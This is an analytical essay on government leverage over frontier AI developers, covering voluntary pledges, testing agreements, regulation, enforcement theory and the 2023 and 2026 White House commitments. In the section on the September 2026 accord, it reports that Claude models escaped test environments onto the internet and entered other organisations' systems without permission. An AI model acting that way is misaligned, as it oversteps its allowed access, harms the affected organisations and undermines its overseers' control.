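# How governments govern AI companies through partnership, and when they have leverage

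## The range of arrangements between governments and AI companies

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, which are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have tried many ways of influencing what they build, how they test it and when they release it. Some of these arrangements are promises that a company can drop without penalty, others are contracts, and a few are laws or orders backed by fines and bans. A government has leverage over a developer when it can get the company to do something it otherwise would not, because refusing would leave the company worse off than complying. Much of what both sides call partnership involves no leverage. This is not necessarily a failure, since the two sides sometimes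 want the same thing, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government changed anything.

### What each side controls

A developer's main asset is the trained model, which exists as a large file of numbers (the weights) on machines that the company owns or rents. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Developers also employ the people who know how to train the next model, and they hold the contracts for the chips and data centres that training requires. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers. Few public bodies try to match this spending, and industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*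 (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index.

Developers' knowledge may matter more than their assets. They know which data went into a model, which safety problems turned up in development and how the model scored on internal tests. They also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. They keep much of this secret. Stanford HAI found that developers now release several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without disclosing even basic facts such as their size or how long training took. So a government that wants to write a rule for such a model usually has to first ask the company what the model can do.

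Governments make the law and decide who may sell in their territory. They buy software in bulk. They can use export controls to require a licence before a firm supplies certain technology to foreigners. They hold classified knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons, that a developer needs to judge whether its model is dangerous in that field. They also grant the permits for land and power lines. Developers want a lot of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their models internally, lists what developers had asked of the US government under the name of "voluntary partnerships". Anthropic wanted 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and faster security clearances for AI staff, while OpenAI proposed custom models trained on classified data. By comparison, Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York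 state draws at its peak.

Some countries have far more of these powers than others. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and it produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 35. Washington and Beijing can therefore exercise these powers over staff, chips and weights within their own borders. The European Union has a few developers, but its main leverage over American ones is its control of access to its market.

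### From a company acting alone to state ownership

The arrangements can be roughly ordered by how much control over a model's release has passed from the company to the state.

At one end of the range, the company acts alone, and the government asks nothing of it. The company decides whether to release a model, its own staff see the evidence, and outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, before a model is released, no established mechanism exists for checking the developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

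Companies can also make those intentions public through a pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and that December a Chinese industry alliance released pledges by 17 companies. The company still decides on release and selects the evidence. If it stays out or breaks its word, it risks little beyond embarrassment. One study of earlier pledges, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that companies had kept them unevenly.

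Under a testing agreement, government staff examine a model before its public release and see evidence that the public does not. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The company still decides whether to release the model, and it can decline to take part without legal penalty. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up another voluntary scheme,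 which gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Even where agreements are formally voluntary, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and constant consultation around big launches, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Once companies wait for permission that no law requires, a voluntary agreement becomes de facto licensing and can constrain them more than some statutes do.

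Licensing private auditors would add a third party to the arrangement between government and developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a legislature authorise a commission to license private standard-setting bodies, and that developers opt in to certification by one of them. Developers that met the agreed standard would get a safe harbour, or protection from legal liability. They would still decide when to release, while the private body would see the evidence and the commission would periodically audit that body. A developer that refused to join, or that broke the standard, would face the courts without the protection, which would matter more the more it feared being sued.

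In a joint project, governments and companies do the development work together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would get most of the advanced chips first and carry out most frontier training runs, cutting the number of leading projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The partnership would then decide on release, and its members would hold the evidence. The plan wouldn't ban private developers. Those that refused to join could train smaller models or build on the partnership's, but this would still be a major sacrifice for a company whose business is to have the best model.

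Under binding regulation, the state no longer needs companies' consent, but it may still leave release decisions to them. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of general-purpose models to document and disclose information, but let them choose when to launch. SB 53, for example, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Regulators see whatever evidence the law entitles them to. A company that refuses to comply can face a fine or, under some laws, a market ban, which is an order that stops it from offering a model or service in a country or region. Under stricter regimes, the state decides on release, as in China, which requires companies to register models.

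State ownership is at the far end of the range, and it takes two forms that people often confuse. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, separates "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes, and rejects both as dangerous for competition and innovation. A state that fully owns a company decides on release, can see everything, and can replace managers who refuse. A small shareholding gives it none of these powers. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% stake in leading AI companies for US sovereign funds. A 5% shareholder shares in the profits but would not normally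 control a launch, so in terms of who decides, such a stake is closer to the pledges than to nationalisation.

A company can be at several points in this range at once. By mid-June 2026, Anthropic had its own safety policy, a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, and a record of classified government work. The Commerce Department had also issued an export-control order against Anthropic's newest models.

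### Two meanings of "public-private partnership"

Officials use the phrase "public-private partnership" for several of these arrangements, but it has an older, much more exact meaning. The World Bank's *What is a PPP* defines it as a long-term contract under which a private party provides a public asset or service, bears significant risk and management responsibility, and earns according to performance. In the standard case, a toll road, the company finances and builds the road, runs it for perhaps 20 to 30 years, and earns its income from the tolls. The contract specifies what service the road must provide and leaves the method to the company. If the service stays far below the agreed level, the government should be able to cancel the contract. The World Bank also advises setting the termination payments so that the company can never easily escape its obligations by quitting.

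Even in infrastructure, public-private partnerships have no internationally accepted definition, as the World Bank acknowledges. A 2008 OECD description, reproduced in the PPP Certification guide, ranges from loose, informal partnerships to formal joint ventures. Cyber security policy adopted the looser kind long before AI policy did. Carr (2016), in *Public-private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, found the partnership central to American and British strategy but "a nebulous arrangement", with open questions about who was responsible when privately owned infrastructure became a national security problem. *Optimising Cyber Security Public–Private Partnerships*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly criticises vague generalities.

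AI policy also uses the word "partnership" loosely. CAISI's parent agency called its earlier testing agreements "partnerships", and the Congressional Research Service lists "public-private partnerships for AI innovation" among the pillars of federal policy. But a testing agreement has very little in common with the toll road. The company provides no public asset, its pay doesn't depend on the result, and it owns the model throughout. Of the arrangements described above, only a joint project comes close to being a partnership in the contractual sense, and only if the parties actually share cost, risk and control.

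A contractual arrangement gives the government leverage because the government can withhold payment or cancel, and because the contract is designed to make leaving expensive. A company can refuse or leave a voluntary AI agreement without a legal penalty, so the agreement itself gives the government no such leverage. Any leverage the government has comes from outside the agreement, such as from a contract the company hopes to win or a law it hopes to avoid.

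### Four questions for every case

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five proposals for governing AI by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They left out when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed it. Their questions suit plans, but the following four are better for judging whether the arrangements governments have tried made any difference.

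A government gains nothing from a promise to do what the company would have done anyway. Some caution is in a developer's own interest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by AI researchers, reports that worries about safety have become a leading obstacle to business adoption. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release on its own initiative. But market incentives are limited, because a developer that delays a launch for more tests can lose customers to a less careful rival, and many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product. The statement also observes that experts had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year, and had known how to prevent them, for years, yet companies left alone did not prevent them. A government could make a difference in such cases, but they are also the ones where a request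 alone is least likely to work.

Governments can offer companies practical benefits or status in return for cooperation. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), firms that join the American programme for AI exports get faster export-licence reviews, priority access to federal credit and diplomatic help abroad. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June 2026 executive order appeals to large developers because they would help to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models, and could keep smaller competitors out. That motive is hard to prove, but press reports said the review period was cut from 90 days to 30 to win over a sceptical industry. This suggests that companies have some say in how much they cooperate.

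A government's threat works only if the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance that it is imposed) exceeds what the company gains by refusing. Its credibility depends partly on legal authority. Just Security points out that the executive order invoked no statute, so a compulsory permit scheme built on it would have failed in court, whereas export controls rest on statutes with civil and criminal penalties. Credibility also depends on how much carrying out the threat would harm the government's own interests. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models that same June, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that Washington had made its own export strategy irrelevant. The Cairo Review adds that such interventions make openly available Chinese models more attractive to foreign buyers. A government will also hesitate to act against a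 company whose models it needs for its own defence.

*Did that power exist beforehand?* A standing power is a legal power, with staff able to use it, that exists before the event it is meant for. An improvised power is a law written for another purpose that a government applies to an AI company because nothing fits better. Governments find it hard to build standing powers in time, since major legislation takes years and the best models improve from month to month. Improvised powers are quicker, but nobody has settled in advance who decides or on what evidence. The Cairo Review concluded that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials appeared to have improvised a decision process in the June dispute. A new law or order also needs staff and money to carry it out. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities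 found with AI, but the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the department had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

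## When a threatened penalty changes what a company does

The practice of weighing an expected penalty against the gain from refusing comes from the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, set aside theories that offenders have unusual characters or upbringings. Becker assumed instead that people break the law when they expect to be better off than they would be spending the same time and money on something else. If Y is what the offender gains, f is the penalty in money and p is the probability of having to pay it, then the expected utility of the offence (its benefit averaged over the possible outcomes) is

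p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts money into utility. For a company that cares only about its average financial result, this reduces to a simple test. The company complies when p × f is larger than what it gains by refusing.

Attitudes to risk complicate this a little. Doubling the probability of a penalty while halving its size leaves p × f the same, but it deters an offender who likes risk more and a cautious one less. Judges commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity does. Becker showed that in this model they can only be right if offenders like risk. A start-up whose survival depends on its next launch may act as if it likes risk, since a penalty can't take more than the company has.

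### A fine and a ban compared

The effect of a threatened fine depends heavily on the chance of enforcement. Suppose a regulator asks a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion to delay a new model for more tests, which would cost the company $1 billion. The law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models, so the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. If the company puts the chance of a fine at 20%, the expected fine is $300 million, and it launches anyway. To change that decision with a fine alone, the regulator would have to raise the chance above two in three, or legislators would have to raise the cap above 10% of turnover.

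Suppose the regulator can ban the company for six months from a market that brings in a fifth of its revenue. The ban would cost $5 billion. At the same 20% chance, the expected cost is $1 billion, which equals the gain from refusing. If the company also risked the fine, the expected cost would be $1.3 billion and it would wait for the tests.

These figures count all lost revenue as a loss. A company that stops serving a market saves some running costs, which weakens the threat of a ban, but it may also permanently lose customers to a rival. The example also assumes that the company avoids the delay by refusing. If the regulator can impose the fine and still require the tests, the company gains much less by refusing, and even a modest fine might be enough to make it comply.

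### When a company would rather leave

A government can threaten only what a company has at stake in its territory. If complying costs more than the company earns there, the company will leave.

Suppose the developer in the example would face the same delay with each year's new model, costing it $1 billion a year. It earns $10 billion a year in the large market, so it would rather comply than leave. It earns only $500 million a year in a small country that provides 1% of its revenue, so it would lose less by leaving that country than by delaying the model worldwide, even if it were certain the country would ban it. A bigger fine would not help, because a company with no offices or money in the country could leave without paying.

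The small country can still win cheaper concessions. If it asks for safety warnings in the local language and a complaints office, which together cost $20 million a year, the company keeps $480 million by agreeing. The company would probably also accept a three-month delay that applied only there, which would cost about $125 million. It would refuse demands that change the model or the launch date for everyone. But several small countries could make such a demand together. Three of this size would put $1.5 billion a year at stake, and a single delay would satisfy all of them.

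### Threats that companies discount

In the example so far, the government already has the power to impose the ban. If it needs a new law first, the company will take the threat less seriously. If the company thinks the bill has a 30% chance of passing, the expected cost of refusing falls from $1 billion to $300 million. If the law would also take three years, and the company discounts future losses at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $225 million. Even this is probably too high, since the law may not apply to a model launched before it took effect, and in three years the company will have replaced that model several times.

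An existing power can also lose its force if the government would regret using it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government can choose the best policy at every moment and still get a worse result than if it had bound itself to a rule, because people act on what they expect it to do later. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates this with a flood. A government may announce that it won't bail out flood victims, hoping that people will build elsewhere. Once a flood has destroyed homes, though, helping the victims is the better policy. The public has seen such bailouts before, so it doesn't believe the announcement.

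A government that threatens to ban an AI model could easily end up in the same position. Suppose that by the time the company refuses a test, hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces use its model every day. A ban would disrupt them at once. Much of its benefit would come later and be hard to see, because it would come from other companies taking the next threat seriously. The company can predict that officials will hesitate. If it lowers its estimate of the chance of a ban from 20% to 5%, the expected cost drops to $250 million. The company also has a reason to make public bodies depend on its product before any dispute begins.

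Kydland and Prescott's answer was to limit the government's discretion, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same reasoning to bank regulation and taxes. For AI, a law could require a ban whenever a company refused a test, whatever ministers thought at the time. But legislators can't foresee every case, and an automatic ban would apply even when withdrawing the model did more harm than leaving it in use. A government could also keep a second supplier ready, so that carrying out the threat would do the government less harm.

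### The enforcement pyramid

Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that a regulator should have a series of increasingly severe responses, which they drew as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator goes only as high as it needs to and comes back down once the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the base, because companies would know that harsher steps would follow if they didn't cooperate.

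They thought that a regulator with one drastic power was often worse off than one with several lesser powers. Their example is an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air. The public would accept this only for an extraordinary offence, so the station can safely ignore the agency over ordinary ones. The same logic applies to the invented developer. A two-month suspension from the large market would cost it about $1.7 billion. If it thought the suspension 70% likely, the expected cost would be nearly $1.2 billion, more than that of a six-month ban it thought 20% likely.

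The rule for moving up and down the pyramid comes from game theory. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on the work of John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to exploit the other but both do badly if both do so. When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy called tit for tat often does well. The regulator starts by cooperating, retaliates as soon as the company cheats, and cooperates again once the company complies.

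Ayres and Braithwaite's second reason for starting gently departs from Becker's model. In fieldwork on nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Braithwaite met managers who did expensive things simply because the law required them, sometimes even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Treating these managers as cheats insulted them and made them less willing to police themselves. The book also cites Chester Bowles, who had helped run American price controls in the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply as long as the threat to the 5% was credible. If AI developers are at all similar, a regulator that opens with penalties may lose cooperation that it would have had without them.

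Ayres and Braithwaite proposed another pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the state moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The next level is ordinary regulation, with penalties at officials' discretion, and the top level is regulation with automatic penalties. An industry association that fears the upper levels has a reason to discipline members who might provoke the government.

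The evidence for this is mixed. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a group that Braithwaite and his colleagues called "benign big guns", which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank, for instance, could take over other banks. But Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the rest. Braithwaite also described the theory as tentative in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. In at least one case, regulators did well by reversing the order. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) reports that officials enforcing new energy-efficiency rules began strictly and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. A regulator of frontier models might also want to start strictly, since it often knows little about the companies at first and one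 bad launch could do a lot of damage.

### What threats do to candour

Threats may also make companies less honest with regulators. This would be a serious problem in AI, where regulators rely heavily on what developers tell them.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept part of this objection. They observed that friendly inspectors got much more information than those who behaved like tough law enforcers. In coal mines and nursing homes, managers would take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the repair. But people informed on others partly because they feared punishment themselves and thought that whoever cooperated would be punished last. An agency that never punished anyone would not give them that reason to inform.

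Regulators can also reward honesty directly. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) examined a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that offers companies lower penalties if they disclose their own violations. On the invented figures above, a company that had broken the rules and saw a 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine would gain by confessing only if this cut the fine below $300 million. So where the chance of detection is low, the discount has to be very large. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that they were right to do so.

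This is encouraging, but it may not fully apply to AI. An environmental inspector can check a company's account by taking samples at its factory, but a body that tests AI models may struggle to discover an internal result that the developer has left out. The developer therefore risks less by staying silent.

### Regulators too weak to climb

An enforcement pyramid is little use to an agency that can't impose the severe penalties near the top. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a study by Keith Hawkins of British water-pollution inspectors, who had only tiny fines available and relied heavily on bluff. The inspectors presented prosecution as the inevitable result of resistance, and emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court rather than the fine. Ayres and Braithwaite wondered how long this could last in a country as litigious as the United States. Frontier AI developers can afford good legal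 advice, so they would probably find out quickly how weak the actual penalties were.

Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, replies that a weak regulator can escalate through a network of allies. He and his colleagues developed this idea for poor countries, which struggle to escalate against powerful corporations alone. The three small countries that made one demand together would be a simple example. Braithwaite also wants third parties involved in regulation everywhere, because he thinks companies will otherwise use their money to capture and corrupt the regulator. *Responsive Regulation* suggests trade unions and citizens' groups for this role.

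### Self-regulation under the threat of a law

A threat of legislation is a weak penalty for any one launch because, as explained above, the law would be delayed and uncertain. The threat can still influence an industry that wants to prevent the law altogether. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. Companies agree to regulate themselves, and do it properly, because they believe the state will otherwise regulate them. The paper *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* describes this as a widespread assumption among people who study public policy.

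The assumption that a threatened penalty changes what a company does seems to be half right. Heritier's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* examines voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but it faded once they had headed off the law, and they carried out their promises under weak oversight. How well each industry performed depended on its market incentives.

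If AI companies behave the same way, a pledge will be most attractive to them when a bill looks likely to pass, and much of the pressure to keep it will disappear if the bill fails. This is one plausible reason companies have kept their earlier AI pledges unevenly. A legislature could avoid the problem by passing the law first and suspending it for as long as the industry met agreed targets. If the industry missed them, officials could end the suspension without another vote. But the industry would have less to gain from such a deal, because the law would already have passed.

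### Informal threats and the courts

Agencies can also threaten companies without making a rule, through warning letters, speeches and private meetings. Legal scholars mostly regard the practice as an abuse, but Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended it for industries that are changing quickly and that officials don't yet understand, conditions that frontier AI clearly meets. In such an industry, Wu argued, a formal rule would lock in decisions based on poor information for years, while doing nothing would leave the public without a say just as companies were settling how the industry would work. An agency can make a threat quickly and withdraw it if it proves mistaken. Wu considered informal threats much harder to justify in mature industries.

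Brito (2014) replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that agencies can instead open an inquiry, hold workshops or make an emergency rule. Brito also found a contradiction in Wu's claim that companies are free to ignore a threat, since the purpose of a threat is to change what they do. If threats change behaviour, mistaken threats do harm, and officials make more mistakes in industries they don't understand. Brito's main example is a company that sold small, powerful magnets as a desk toy. After reports that children had swallowed the magnets, the US consumer safety regulator complained about the age label, and the company changed it and added warnings. On Brito's account, the regulator's threats nevertheless drove the company out of business. The case shows how much an agency can do to a company before any court has looked at the evidence, though it doesn't show that the regulator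 was wrong about the product, since the danger to children was real.

Brito's strongest point is the lack of review. The US Food and Drug Administration often sends drug companies letters that accuse them of violations and set a deadline. It has sometimes also advised government purchasers not to deal with a company until it fixes the problem. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so companies often have little choice but to comply. When a company sued, the agency would argue that the letter was not a final decision and that the court should not yet hear the case. Wu's safeguard is a list of uses of threats that officials should presume to be abusive, such as getting around limits that Congress has set. Brito points out that Wu names nobody to enforce it. The US Constitution also places some limits on what officials may threaten.

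Companies with enough money can sometimes get a court to intervene. In 2004 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Michael Powell, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users. No rule required this. The next year the commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the investigation without admitting wrongdoing. The commission later tried to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a far larger company, which sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had no authority over Comcast's internet service. The biggest AI developers could also afford to sue, though one that sells heavily to the government might decide, like the drug companies, that winning in court was not worth losing the government's business.

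## Company safety policies and pledges to the White House

A developer acting alone sets the rules in its safety framework and decides when to change them. Developers that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) may revise their frameworks as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

### How a safety framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. Each field has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, such as filters on dangerous answers and tighter security around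 the weights. For models that reach the Critical threshold, it also promises safeguards during development.

A group of senior staff reviews the test results and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. No outsider has a vote. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and can rewrite any part of the policy.

OpenAI rewrote part of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets the company loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. One argument for this clause is that holding back a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But the clause also makes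 OpenAI's promise depend on its least careful rival. If every developer had a similar clause, a single reckless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

OpenAI published the change, as the Seoul commitments ask. So a company can weaken its framework and still keep its pledge.

### Anthropic's training delay

Companies sometimes do more than they have promised. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment,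 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Its smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or less than half a day for each week that Anthropic waits. An effect this small is unsurprising if rivals keep training at full speed and Anthropic makes up some of the lost time through its smaller experiments.

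The estimate covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of security work could still make Anthropic's own model much safer, whatever its rivals do. But one company can't slow the whole field much by waiting. This is a fairly strong argument for governments to get involved, because they could ask all the leading developers to wait at once.

Anthropic's decision also makes its pledges harder to interpret. If the company will delay its most important project when no one requires it to, then the fact that it kept a promise to a government is weak evidence that the government changed its behavior.

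### The commitments of 2023

The White House first obtained a set of safety promises from frontier developers in July 2023. Seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments:

- test models for security before release, partly with independent experts
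- share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks
- report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their appropriate uses
- prioritise research on risks to society
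- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind the leaders could have signed it without having any model it covered. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

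The commitments left the hardest decisions to the companies. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that companies promised to test their models but didn't say how a bad result would affect the launch. No company promised to brief senior managers on the results before a launch, or to let outside experts test the final version rather than an earlier one. The companies also promised to release weights "only when intended", which left Meta free to keep publishing its models' weights while most of the others kept theirs private.

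The companies made the 2023 commitments under some threat of a law. The White House announced that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation, and the companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House issued the order, but a later administration rescinded it. Congress has passed no general law to replace the commitments, which have therefore outlasted most of the pressure on the companies.

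### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most thorough check on the 2023 pledges. It splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worded directly from the White House text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cyber security practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

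The researchers searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

On average, the companies met slightly over half of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and none of the other ten companies scored above 60%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

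Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and the other five met at most two of the three indicators. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but these scores can't average more than 20.8%.) The average for outside reporting of vulnerabilities was 34%. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise the rewards.

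Some good results mean less than they seem to. The average for watermarking and similar methods was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so met several indicators automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, but companies also share this information to sell their models. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organisations, although its use of end-to-end encryption makes child abuse harder to detect.

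The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the study measured what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose anything to the public. A company could have excellent security without disclosing it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Several of the signatories that scored zero for protecting weights hardly develop models at all. Still, at least one company had published enough to meet each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

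The study can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because it has no comparison with what the companies would have done without them. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the next eight scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' normal business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the pledges may have had the least effect on the companies that scored best.

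Information sharing with the government is one of the more plausible effects of the pledges. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on this indicator, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, access to their models. But the government needed a new public body with its own testers to make use of the promise to share information, and the other 14 companies had made the same promise without signing such an agreement.

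The researchers recommended more precise commitments, suited to each company's business, with some way for the public to check whether companies kept them. For instance, a company could publish a report after six months on what it had done and whether it would have done it without the commitment.

### The accord of September 2026

The next major pledge came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 pledge, have not signed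 this one.

The document, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it too. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes any problems.

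This improves on 2023 in one respect, since an outsider would examine the controls themselves. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the four layers don't include a report to the public or the government. The public could still know as little about compliance as it did after the earlier pledges.

The accord had no deadlines, set no penalty for breaking it and named nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When reporters asked about misuse, he said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could respond. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that this list left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

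A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then took up the accord. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman in charge of the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on the first dates.

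| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

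The dates make the promises easier to check, but most of them are deadlines for setting things up. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards due in January are the companies' own. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) also commits each company only to "aim" for a board committee meeting, so a company that never held one could argue that it had kept its word.

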